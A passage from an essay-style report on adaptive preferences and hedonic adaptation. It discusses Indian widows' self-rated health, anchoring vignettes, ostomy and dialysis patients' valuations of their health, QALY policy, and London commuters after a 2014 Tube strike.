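Sen found the same mismatch between Indian states. In 1992 life expectancy was more than 70 years in Kerala and 57 in India as a whole, yet Kerala had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh had very high mortality and very little reported illness. Sen also cites a comparison by Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen, in which Americans reported most illnesses at even higher rates than Keralans did. Judged by self-reports alone, Bihar would seem healthier than Kerala, and Kerala healthier than the United States. Sen repeated the argument in the British Medical Journal in 2002. That article did much to make researchers sceptical of self-reports, according to *In general, how do you feel today?*, a review of research on self-rated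 health among older Indians.

His explanation is that seeing doctors regularly makes people healthier and also teaches them more about what is wrong with them. Kerala had more schooling and more public clinics than other states, so its people were better able to recognise an illness and more willing to do something about it.

Some of the mismatch could arise even if everyone reported accurately. A hospital that keeps a diabetic alive for twenty years lowers the death rate and raises the number of sick people. When chronic diseases first spread through a country, they may also affect the rich most because of how the rich live, a possibility mentioned in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (Jyani, Prinja and colleagues, 2023). Mortality is a useful check on reported illness, but they measure different things.

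### What had adapted?

Economists and philosophers often cite the widows as a case of adaptive preference, although the interviewers asked them only to describe their health, not to rank it against anything else. Sen himself separates how people feel about their situation from what they prefer. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) sees nothing puzzling in a person who has learnt to be happy without something they still value, which is hedonic adaptation with the preference intact. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) goes further and describes deprived people who reduce their desires to fit what seems feasible, which is much closer to Elster's account. The same passage also mentions people who are unaware that things could change, are resigned, or accept the existing order as legitimate. There are at least five possible readings of the survey.

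On the **adaptive preference** reading, the widows had come to care less about being healthy because health was out of reach, so they would have given up less to get it. No one asked them what they would give up, but Jyani and colleagues asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states a similar question, using the time trade-off method. Each person considered ten fixed descriptions of poor health, covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The value of a health state is $x/10$, where $x$ is the number of healthy years that the person found exactly as good as ten years in that state. Someone who finds seven healthy years exactly as good as ten years with bad knees values bad knees at 0.7.

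Valuations differed by age, religion, state of residence and several other characteristics, but not by sex, education, wealth or marital status. People with ailments also gave the same described state a lower value than healthy people did, which is the opposite of what this reading predicts. The study is decent evidence that disadvantaged Indians care about health as much as others do, at least when somebody describes the poor health to them. But its conclusion that social position can't explain inequalities in reported illness goes too far, because a person can value a described illness just as her neighbour does and still fail to notice or mention her own.

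Hedonic adaptation may have made a widow's joints trouble her less, even if they ached as before. Sen suggests something like this when he says that Indian women accept more discomfort and illness as part of ordinary life. If the pain itself had faded, her answer would have been partly right, because pain is part of ill health. Sen grants that a doctor can hardly diagnose pain in someone who feels none. But this explanation doesn't easily fit the widowers, who had lived through the same famine and apparently had not adapted. Women may have had longer to get used to discomfort, but that is a guess.

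**Lack of medical information.** This reading has good support for particular diseases. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a person can have it for years without adapting to anything. Such ignorance could explain a good deal about Bihar but explains less about Singur, because a woman doesn't need a diagnosis to say that her health is indifferent.

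The widows may have felt as unwell as the widowers but used the scale differently, keeping the word "indifferent" for something worse. Researchers can look for this by comparing how people with similar disabilities rate their health. Chen and Mahal (2010) did so in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, using a national survey from 1995–96, and found that the region where an older woman lives generally affects how she perceives her health.

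The widows may not have adapted at all, and may just not have wanted to say that they were unwell. Jensen describes how people avoid widows as bad luck and make them unwelcome at festivals. A widow who depended on relatives, who may have been listening, had reason to keep her complaints from a stranger. She may also have answered for her whole family instead of herself. Sen discusses reports that rural Indian women sometimes do this when someone asks about their own welfare. He doubts this means that personal welfare is an alien idea to them, since such perceptions change quickly with politics and paid work.

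The survey can't settle which explanation is right, but the breakdown of the answers helps a little. If the widows had been ignorant of disease, we would expect them to report less definite illness than the widowers, but they reported about as much. The two groups differed only in how often they used a mild, vague word for their health, which suggests that the widows either had a stricter standard for using it or were unwilling to apply it to themselves. The answers are also consistent with discomfort that had faded. A weaker preference for health has the least support.

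### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes, a method set out by Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues in 2004, test directly whether people use a scale differently. Respondents rate their own health, then use the same scale to rate a few fictional people. Everyone gets the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings of these people must come from the raters.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and the fictional people are as follows:

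- Person A walks to the market and back without pain.
- Person B makes the same walk but has to rest twice, and has aching knees most evenings.
- Person C can't leave the house without help and is in pain every day.

| | Widow's rating | Widower's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 9 | 8 |
| Person B | 7 | 4 |
| Person C | 4 | 2 |
| Own health | 6 | 5 |

The widow is healthier on the raw scores, 6 to 5. But she places herself below B and the widower places himself above B, so he is healthier relative to the same three people.

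To put a number on the difference, an analyst can convert her score to his scale. Her 6 is two-thirds of the way from her rating of C (4) to her rating of B (7). The same point on his scale is

$$2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(4-2) \approx 3.3,$$

so the corrected comparison is 3.3 to 5. The ordering needs only the ratings in the table, whereas the 3.3 also assumes that both of them space their scores evenly between C and B.

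The method assumes that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way and that each person judges herself by the same standard as the fictional people. Reluctance to complain violates the second assumption. A widow might say that B is in poor health but describe her own identical knees as fine, and the correction would then wrongly treat her as healthier than B. Vignettes also don't help with undiagnosed disease, since she can't report high blood pressure she doesn't know about.

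The vignettes also don't show *why* a standard differs. Someone who has spent her life among people with aching knees may give B a 7 because she thinks such knees are normal. The vignettes would pick this up as a different use of the scale, but it may well result from deprivation, and it is close to what Sen had in mind.

In a 2008 study, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues used vignettes in India, Indonesia and China and found that social groups used the health scales differently. Correcting for this tended to widen the estimated health gap between rich and poor and, except in China, to narrow the gap between education levels. Overall, the bias was not large, and was much smaller than one would expect from the Singur figures.

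### Do poorer Indians under-report illness?

If deprivation makes people overlook or play down illness, poor and uneducated Indians might report less of it than others. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in 2009 with three national surveys from the 1990s and 2004. On all four measures they looked at, including recent sickness and poor self-rated health, people with no education reported more ill health than those with the most education. They concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reports.

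This finding is a serious problem for the claim that self-reports in India generally reverse the real differences in health, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate. Suppose 40% of people without schooling are ill and 15% of graduates are. If the first group reports only three-fifths of its illness and the graduates report all of theirs, the reported rates will be 24% and 15%. People without schooling still report more illness, but the gap has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 9. The finding is also compatible with Sen's comparison across states. Poor people could report more illness than rich people within both Bihar and Kerala, while Keralans of every class report more than Biharis.

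The evidence on adaptation outside health is also mixed. LibreTexts quotes David Clark's judgement that evidence from development studies gives only limited support to the adaptation argument. It also describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970, which comes closer to studying preferences because it looked at choices. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who stayed. This could be adaptation, but poorer teenagers might also have known less about what a qualification was worth or had better reasons to start earning.

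### Judging a preference by its content

Martha Nussbaum judges a preference by whether it is compatible with a decent life. In *Women and Human Development*, she describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with such things. She later left him, and now helps other women report violence to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and didn't protest because she knew nothing would change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

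These cases involve different changes. Vasanti never stopped minding the abuse, so she gained the idea that she had a right to be free of it. The women in Andhra Pradesh seem mostly to have learned something. Jayamma comes nearest to Elster's fox, but there is no sign that she once wanted equal pay and then gave up on it. An account like Elster's, based on wants that shrank, would miss people who never had the chance to form them.

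The Andhra Pradesh case also shows how badly a satisfaction survey can mislead. By Nussbaum's account, the women became much more discontented after the programme arrived, so an official who judged it only by their satisfaction might have cancelled it.

The philosopher Serene Khader turned the content-based approach into a definition in 2011. As LibreTexts reports it, an adaptive preference meets three conditions:

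1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. We don't think she would have formed it under better conditions.

If a widow refuses free treatment for a serious chest infection, her refusal meets the first condition, and poverty and neglect may well satisfy the second. The third requires a judgement about what she would want if she had grown up with enough food, schooling and medical care. Comparisons with similar women who did have these things could support that judgement, but can't prove it in her case. Her answer to the interviewer in 1944 would not qualify, because "my health is fine" is a report and not a preference.

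Khader's definition has an advantage over Elster's because it covers lifelong deprivation, but it also groups together several different processes. The widow might refuse treatment because she has given up on being well, or because she thinks the medicine is poison. Both refusals could meet all three of Khader's conditions, but only the second would end if a nurse explained what the medicine does.

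### Who decides what counts as flourishing?

Anyone who calls another person's preference adaptive risks paternalism. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, contrasts Sen's position with the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. Nussbaum herself puts the charge more bluntly, asking who feminists are to tell real women what is good for them.

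She replies that it is a mistake either to ignore people's wants or to accept all of them. A government that accepted every preference would have to leave Jayamma's wages alone because she doesn't object to them. If it ignored preferences, it would disregard the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh like the changes and wouldn't go back. Their approval is worth something, but as with Elster's labourer, approval afterwards can't settle the matter. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, adds that the political goal is capability, not actual functioning, so the state should make sure that a widow *can* see a doctor and leave the decision to her.

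That answers much of the charge but brings back the original problem. If a widow stays away from a new clinic because she has learned to expect nothing, respecting her choice leaves her as ill as before. LibreTexts argues more generally that the capability approach treats an unused opportunity as a free choice, which may be wrong when preferences are adaptive.

Khader replies that a development worker who suspects an adaptive preference should first find out, in discussion with the people concerned, how it affects their basic flourishing. If the suspicion holds up, the worker and those people should look together for a way to change things. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing basic and rather vague because cultures agree more about its minimum than about the best life. She also warns outsiders of three mistakes. They may blame a woman's psychology for what is really a lack of options, as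 when she avoids the clinic because the bus fare costs as much as a day's food. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a mother goes without medicine to keep her daughter in school. Or they may fail to recognise a good life because it looks unfamiliar.

This is a better safeguard than a definition alone, because a conversation could correct each of these mistakes. But an outsider still has to decide whose preferences look suspicious enough to discuss. And, as with the widows of Singur, a woman who won't tell an interviewer that she feels unwell may not tell a development worker either, at least until she has some reason to think it will help her.

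## Ostomy and dialysis patients: satisfaction recovers, the wish for health remains

The interviewers in Singur asked widows how healthy they were, but not what they would have given to be healthier. Medical researchers have asked both kinds of question of people on kidney dialysis and people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the large bowel empties into a bag. Most of these patients are in fairly normal spirits, yet many would give up part of their remaining lives to regain the lost function.

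Hedonic adaptation would explain why patients' satisfaction recovers, but in one study it rose only in patients whose loss was permanent. That looks much more like adaptive preference, as in the fable of the fox and the grapes.

### How feelings fade

Frederick and Loewenstein's 1999 review, *Hedonic Adaptation*, compares adaptation to the way your eyes adjust when you walk indoors on a sunny afternoon. At first you can hardly see, but once your eyes adjust, you can notice a single bulb going out in a hall lit by hundreds. Adaptation makes new conditions bearable and small changes in them easier to detect.

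In one widely used model, a person's feeling depends on the gap between her circumstances and the level she is used to. Let $X_t$ be how good her circumstances are in month $t$, and $A_t$ the level that feels neutral to her. Then

$$A_t = aX_{t-1} + (1-a)A_{t-1}, \qquad u_t = X_t - A_t,$$

where $u_t$ is her feeling and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose a woman's bodily functioning is 10 before an operation and 4 afterwards, and $a$ is 0.5. In the first month she feels −6. In the next three months she feels −3, −1.5 and −0.75, although her body is no better. But full function would still feel 6 points better than what she has, in the fourth month as much as in the first. Nothing in the model makes her stop wanting it.

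In the model, only the past matters, but Frederick and Loewenstein point out that expectations matter too. Prisoners generally adapt to prison but tend to find it harder to bear near the end of their sentences, presumably because they start comparing it with freedom.

They also distinguish two processes that are easy to confuse. In the first, the neutral level shifts. A new prisoner may be so miserable in a seven-foot cell that a nine-foot cell seems hardly any better, but once he is used to his cell he may badly want the larger one. The second is desensitization, which dulls his response to everything, including improvements. A desensitized prisoner stops asking for a larger cell, and an observer might conclude that he has an adaptive preference when he may just feel very little.

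Søren Harnow Klausen and colleagues think psychologists have relied too heavily on comparing hedonic adaptation to sensory adaptation. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, they list eight forms of adaptation. A person may stop feeling the bad thing, or feel it without letting it affect her view of her life. She may play it down, put it in a wider perspective, or come to see her condition as part of who she is. She may rearrange her surroundings, or other people may shield her. She may also develop new preferences or mental habits.

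Some of these are improvements in the person's life rather than changes of feeling or preference. One man in a Danish care home said that a mobility scooter had saved his life because it let him visit old friends in town. If his satisfaction rose, it was because his life had improved. New preferences also restore well-being, but they change how the person ranks things, so a recovered satisfaction rating can hide an adaptive preference or a change of taste.

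People don't get used to everything. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a study of residents near a new highway. Between four and sixteen months after it opened, their irritation stayed the same, and the share who thought they would never adjust to the noise rose from 30% to 52%. There is also less evidence of adaptation to diseases that keep getting worse, such as multiple sclerosis, though adaptation is hard to judge in these cases because the patient has something new to adapt to each year.

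### Fading feelings or falling standards?

A patient's satisfaction might recover because she now expects less, even if her days feel as bad as ever. In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, Kahneman (2008) describes his attempt to show that good fortune shifts expectations in a similar way, by raising them. On the **hedonic treadmill**, a person's feelings drift back to normal after a change, whereas on the **aspiration treadmill** the feelings last but the person's standard for a satisfying life moves. Californians, for example, might be happier than other Americans but report the same satisfaction because they expect more.

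The two ideas make different predictions. If people's standards change but their feelings don't, circumstances should affect their moment-to-moment feelings more than their satisfaction. Kahneman's team asked large samples of women to reconstruct a day, episode by episode, and say how they had felt in each. Income, marriage and education made less difference to these feelings than to satisfaction, the opposite of what Kahneman expected. He was so sure of his hypothesis that he and his colleagues misread the first results as confirming it, but he eventually gave it up.

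The women were not patients, so this doesn't rule out that sick people lower their standards. But if lower standards explained patients' high satisfaction, a researcher who asked patients about their moods many times a day should find that those moods were poor.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 other people. On a happiness scale up to 5, the winners averaged 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The accident victims' average was above the midpoint, and higher than many people would guess, but well below the comparison group's. The researchers interviewed everyone only once, so they couldn't observe anyone adapting. Their study is nevertheless the source of the popular story that lottery winners soon end up no happier than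 anyone else and that people paralysed in accidents recover their old happiness.

Panel surveys, which collect answers from the same people every year, show less recovery in satisfaction after disability. In 2007, Richard Lucas published an analysis of 679 Germans and 272 Britons who had become disabled during such surveys. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little over the following years. The next year, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found partial recovery in British data, roughly 30% after severe disability and 50% after moderate disability.

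Lottery winners also seem to keep some of their gain. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared players who had been equally likely to win, so that only chance decided who won how much. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, with no sign that the effect was wearing off, but had much smaller effects on happiness and mental health. Kahneman found the same split between satisfaction and feeling.

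Ed Diener, Lucas and Christie Scollon had already proposed five revisions to the treadmill theory in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006). They argued that the level people return to is usually above neutral and differs from person to person. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can also move in different directions, so "people adapt" is too vague to test unless we specify which of the three should recover.

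### Dialysis patients' moods

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tracked the feelings of 49 patients with kidney failure who spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same race and sex and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random time in each 90-minute or two-hour period of the day. It asked them to rate how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

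| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood over the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Predicted mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Predicted mood if never ill | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference of 0.13 in actual mood was not statistically significant, though the data can't rule out a real difference of about 0.3. Even that would be far smaller than the difference healthy people imagined. They expected dialysis to make their average mood unpleasant, but the patients' average was clearly pleasant.

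Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the unhappiest may have declined. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and those who answered rated their typical mood at 0.74. This makes serious selection bias less likely, although a single rating of a typical week is a weaker measure than forty reports made during the week.

Patients might also exaggerate their well-being, as the widows of Singur may have done. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a telephone survey that tested for this in people with Parkinson's disease. Half were told that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half thought that university researchers were surveying people in the area. Average life satisfaction was the same in both groups. This result counts against the idea that patients exaggerate their well-being when they know that the survey is about their illness,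 but the test would not detect patients who hide their troubles from everyone.

The remaining worry is scale recalibration. *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), by Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, reports in full the check on people with diabetes and lung disease that Loewenstein and Ubel described. The published list has 25 items (23 circumstances plus the two diseases), not 26, and the researchers compared the order of the items as well as the scores. If patients were simply scoring everything more generously, the order should stay the same.

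Lung patients ranked lung disease as less bad than healthy people did, and diabetes patients did the same for diabetes, but neither group did so for the other's illness. Lacey and colleagues also found that adaptation was incomplete. Lung patients rated their own quality of life at 73.0 out of 100, below the 82.7 healthy people gave their own but above the 54.4 healthy people gave a described case of lung disease.

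This is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use the scale. It doesn't establish that their feelings had adapted, because someone with diabetes also knows more about the disease than healthy people do. She may rank it above an unpleasant commute because injections trouble her less than they used to, or because they were never as bad as other people suppose. In the second case, healthy people would change their view if they learned more.

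### Eighteen months out of 120

Jyani and colleagues used the time trade-off to ask Indians about illnesses that an interviewer described, but researchers have also asked patients about conditions they already have. Loewenstein and Ubel report that when researchers asked colostomy patients to imagine having 120 months to live, the median patient would have given up 18 of them for normal bowel function. That gives life with a colostomy a value of 102/120, or 0.85. In a 1976 study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years.

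This calculation assumes that a distant year matters as much as the next one. Many people care less about distant years, and the months they give up come at the end. If she discounts the future at 5% a year, for example, her answer of 18 months implies a value of about 0.88 instead of 0.85. Her condition is then slightly less bad, but she still wants to be rid of it.

A more serious objection is that patients may want their health back because they overestimate how happy it would make them. The dialysis patients thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, but their healthy counterparts averaged 0.83. Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs versus Experience*, argues that the question itself causes the error, because asking about a colostomy makes a person think about it, which she doesn't do for most of the day. He compares this to a study of car owners. The pleasure they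 said they got from their cars had a correlation of 0.35 with the cars' price, but how much they said they had enjoyed that morning's drive to work had a correlation of zero.

If this were the whole explanation, people who understood adaptation should give up less time. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise meant to teach people about adaptation. Participants recalled good and bad events from their own past and considered whether their feelings had faded, and whether they had faded faster than expected. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some people to do the exercise before answering either a time trade-off or a **standard gamble**, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for a cure. The exercise had no significant effect on either measure for paraplegia, colostomy,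 below-knee amputation or chronic pain.

So people can learn that they would be happier with a disability than they had thought, and still be willing to give up as much as before to avoid it. But these people were imagining the conditions, and nobody has shown in this way that actual patients would still give up 18 months if they knew how little their mood would improve.

Loewenstein and Ubel's explanation is that people care about more than their moods. They may want to be able to travel, swim or work even if they feel fine when they can't. In another study Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people compared two patients who each spent their last 30 days in intensive care, one with less pain, more control and more support for the family. Three-quarters would shorten a healthy life to improve at least some of these things, and the median amount of life given up to improve all of them was 8.3 months.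 If only the total amount of good feeling mattered, no improvement in mood over 30 days could be worth that much. Kahneman might reply that a question about dying makes people think only about dying. Both explanations are probably partly right, in which case the patients' wish for health is real but 18 months may overstate it.

### After the colostomy has gone

Patients who have had a colostomy reversed seem well placed to compare life with and without one, since they have experienced both. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. According to Kahneman, the loss of value was twice as large for former patients as for current ones.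 If current patients would give up 18 months of life to live without a colostomy, former patients would give up about 36.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients had misremembered, perhaps inferring how they had felt from a general idea of what a colostomy does to a life. Kahneman prefers an explanation from **prospect theory**, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current state, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. A current patient would therefore see normal bowel function as a gain, while anyone who already has it would see a colostomy as a larger loss. *It must be awful for them* makes the similar point that patients and healthy people may be judging the same condition from different starting points, without either group simply overvaluing or undervaluing it.

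This result also bears on Elster's reversibility test. Reversing the colostomy reopened the closed option, and the former patients' valuations resembled those of people who had never lost it. On Elster's test, that points to adaptation rather than learning, because patients who had learned that colostomies aren't so bad should still have known it after the reversal. However, the survey compared different people at a single time, so it didn't observe anyone's valuation changing back. The former patients may also have been different from the start, since their colostomies were all reversible and there is some evidence that such patients never adapt.

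### Permanent and reversible ostomies

In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients at a Michigan hospital who had just had an ostomy, either a colostomy or an ileostomy (the equivalent operation on the small bowel). Of the 71 patients who returned the first survey and knew their prognosis, 30 had a permanent ostomy and 41 had one that surgeons might reverse. The researchers predicted that the patients with permanent ostomies would become happier than the others despite their worse prognosis, because hope would stop the others from adapting.

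Patients answered questions one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. One measure was a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

| | One week | Six months | One week, counting only those who also answered at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ostomy | 5.57 | 6.89 | 5.32 (19 people) |
| Reversible ostomy | 5.80 | 5.29 | 5.50 (14 people) |

Life satisfaction, a second measure scored from 1 to 7, showed the same pattern. It rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group. The difference between the groups' trends was statistically significant on both measures. The decline in the reversible group was not significant, so it is safest to conclude only that those patients did not improve, rather than that hope made them worse.

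The model with the moving neutral level can't explain this result. Both groups had the same sort of operation, had lived with it for equally long, and reported similar trouble with leaks and other symptoms, so if feelings faded simply through exposure, both should have improved. Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might make it harder to adapt. Accepting a loss is painful, and people may put it off while they still have a chance of avoiding the loss. They may not want to put effort into adjusting to something temporary. Or they may keep noticing what is wrong with their present life because they can look forward to a better one.

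However, the result depends on only 33 people who gave usable ratings at both one week and six months. The researchers also couldn't assign ostomies at random. They argue that anatomy mostly decides who gets a reversible one, but the groups had different diseases. Of the 30 permanent patients, 18 had cancer, compared with 7 of the 41 others. Some of the permanent group's improvement might therefore have been relief at having survived cancer surgery. The researchers adjusted for the cause of the operation, but an adjustment can't do much in a sample this small.

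By six months, 13 patients in the reversible group reported that surgeons had already reversed their ostomies, and the researchers left out their later ratings. The remaining patients were still waiting, and some may have expected to be rid of the bag by then. If so, their low ratings reflect delay or disappointment as much as hope.

If the finding holds up, it blurs the line between hedonic adaptation and adaptive preference, because the change depended on whether the option was lost for good. In Laurin's experiment with speed limits, people likewise came round to a restriction only when it was certain. A patient with a permanent ostomy would move up the ladder whether she had stopped dwelling on normal bowel function but still wanted it just as much, or had stopped wanting it, like the clerk who no longer wants to be a nurse.

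A time trade-off at one week and again at six months could separate these possibilities, but the 2009 study didn't include one. The colostomy patients who would give up 18 months of life clearly still wished for normal function. Their wish was about half as strong as that of former patients and the public, so it may have shrunk, or it may always have been weaker than healthy people assume.

### Whose valuation should count?

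Health services have to choose between these numbers. They commonly compare treatments in **quality-adjusted life years** (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by the value of the health state in which they are lived. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for. Under its 2022 manual, patients describe their own health, normally on a standard questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and the general public values those descriptions through methods such as the time trade-off. Most countries with a similar system also use public values, but Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency has long preferred values from people living with the condition.

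Patients would not always do better if officials used patients' own, higher valuations. The table gives the QALYs gained from two treatments, using 0.85 as current patients' value for life with a colostomy and 0.70 as a rough figure for the public's, based on a loss twice as large.

| Treatment | Using patients' value (0.85) | Using public's value (0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a colostomy for someone with 10 years to live | 1.5 | 3.0 |
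| Saving the life of someone who will live 10 more years with a colostomy | 8.5 | 7.0 |

Using the patients' value halves the calculated benefit of a cure, because the condition counts as less bad. It raises the calculated benefit of keeping patients alive, because their lives count as more valuable. A patient who wants both treatments has reason to dislike each column, since each gives a lower benefit for one of the treatments.

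The usual argument for using the public's valuations of health conditions is that the public pays for the service and anyone might need it. But members of the public often know little about the conditions they are valuing. Kahneman says that when researchers ask a sighted person about blindness, they mostly measure fear. Loewenstein and Ubel give an example in which people's answers are inconsistent. With one operation for colon cancer, 80% of patients are cured and 20% die. With a second, 80% are cured without complications, 16% die, and 4% survive with a complication, such as a colostomy or a wound that takes a year to heal. More than 90% of people say they would prefer each of the complications to death, yet most choose the first operation.

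Some economists and philosophers distrust patients' answers because patients have adapted to their condition. Polly Mitchell replied in a 2018 article, "Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences", that preferences can adapt to an illness without being adaptive in the sense that worries philosophers, and that adaptation alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. The ostomy studies partly support her. Colostomy patients were willing to give up 18 months of life for normal bowel function, which they would hardly do if they had come to treat it as sour grapes. But her distinction is harder to apply to the patients with permanent ostomies in the 2009 study, whose recovery in satisfaction seems to have depended on losing hope.

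In a 2018 study, Joanna Coast and colleagues looked for adaptive preferences among people near death. They asked 33 hospice patients, 22 people close to them and 17 health professionals to think aloud while filling in the EQ-5D and two questionnaires about capability, meaning what a person is able to do and be. The patients had clearly adapted their lives to their symptoms, and many saw acceptance as a positive choice. But most were well aware of what they had lost, and they generally still judged their health and abilities against those of healthy people, though a few seemed to have lowered that standard. Thinking aloud is useful here because it reveals the comparison behind a rating. However, these patients could remember being well, so the result may not apply to people disabled since birth.

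In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that discounting disabled people's testimony as adaptive begs the question. Suppose a woman who was born blind says that blindness doesn't make her life worse. A critic can dismiss this as an adaptive preference only by assuming that blindness does make her life worse, which is the point in dispute. Barnes notes that we wouldn't dismiss a gay person's satisfaction with being gay in this way, even in a society that made being gay difficult.

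Her objection counts against definitions like Khader's, which depend first on whether a preference is compatible with a person's flourishing. It has less force against a test based on whether a person's ranking has changed, because the woman born blind may never have wanted sight and then given up on it. Barnes's argument also doesn't imply that colostomies are harmless. Taking colostomy patients at their word means accepting both that their days are good and that they would give up a lot to be rid of the bag.

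It would help to have a neutral judge who had lived both with and without the condition. The former colostomy patients show why that is difficult, because they may judge their old lives from their new position. (Healthy people have a related problem, if becoming disabled is what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that a person can't properly assess beforehand.)

In 2002, Paul Menzel, Paul Dolan, Jeff Richardson and Jan Abel Olsen divided adaptation to illness into eight elements and asked what each implies about using patients' valuations. The table below illustrates the elements with an invented ostomy patient, and its last column relates each one to the kinds of change this report distinguishes.

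| Element | What the patient might do | What kind of change is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of her actual state | Say that the bag never leaks, when it often does | False belief |
| Suppressed awareness of full health | Forget what life was like without the bag | Loss of information |
| Better skills | Learn to change the bag in two minutes | A real improvement in her life |
| Adjusted activities | Give up swimming and take up walking | A real improvement, if she enjoys it |
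| Adjusted goals | Care less about sport and more about her grandchildren | Taste change or adaptive preference |
| A new idea of health | Call herself healthy because she has no pain | Scale recalibration, or a change in values |
| Lower expectations | Stop hoping for more than a quiet day | Adaptive preference, or a lower standard |
| Greater stoicism | Train herself to mind less | Character planning |

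Some of these elements clearly deserve weight. If patients become skilled at managing an ostomy, healthy people who ignore those skills will undervalue life with one. Denial and forgetting are reasons to give a patient's answer less weight, because they make it less reliable. Changes in goals and expectations are harder to judge. It may matter whether the patient would endorse the change on reflection, but a time trade-off doesn't record that, or which of the eight elements produced her answer.

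Jessica Begon, in "What Are Adaptive Preferences?" (2015), thinks that much of the dispute arises because people use preferences to judge both what is best for a person and what society owes her. A preference may be a good guide to the first but a poor guide to the second. Calling it adaptive because it is a poor guide to what society owes her doesn't imply that she is irrational or mistaken about her own life. Suppose a wheelchair user has built a life she likes around the few buildings she can enter, and says she has no wish to visit the others. She may be right about what suits her, but the city should still build ramps, because her claim to use public buildings doesn't depend on how much she misses them.

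Begon's view avoids insulting people whose preferences a policy sets aside. It resembles Breakey's point that an adaptive preference can guide a person's own choices without justifying how others allocate opportunities. But someone still has to decide which opportunities people are entitled to, and disabled people may reasonably object if others decide this without them. Begon's view also offers little help in valuing an operation, since NICE can't work out from a right to use public buildings whether reversing a colostomy is worth 1.5 QALYs or 3.

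Loewenstein and Ubel would give that decision to a random sample of citizens who had first learned in detail how patients feel from day to day. The group would then discuss what else matters, such as being able to work or see friends. This would correct some of the public's fear without treating a good mood as proof that nothing is missing. It might not work well, since patients' stories can distract people from more reliable statistics, and the order in which people hear about risks and benefits affects what they choose. The adaptation exercise also suggests that the citizens might come to think life with a colostomy is much happier than they had assumed, yet still give up just as many months to avoid one.

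## London commuters after a strike: learning caused by a constraint

People who had lived both with and without a colostomy were not neutral judges, because their present condition seemed to affect how they saw the other one. Commuters can compare two routes to work much more easily. In February 2014 a strike closed most London Underground stations for up to two days, and some commuters who had to find another way to work kept using it after their old route reopened. The evidence suggests that most of these commuters had learned something, even though their preferences, like those of Elster's fox, changed because an option was closed.

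Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, followed London commuters using data from Oyster cards, the rechargeable cards that Londoners used for about 80% of journeys. The strike began on the evening of 4 February and shut 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the next two days. Every station was open by the morning of 7 February. The researchers selected 18,113 people who took the Underground in the morning rush on all 18 ordinary working days in their data and on at least one strike day.

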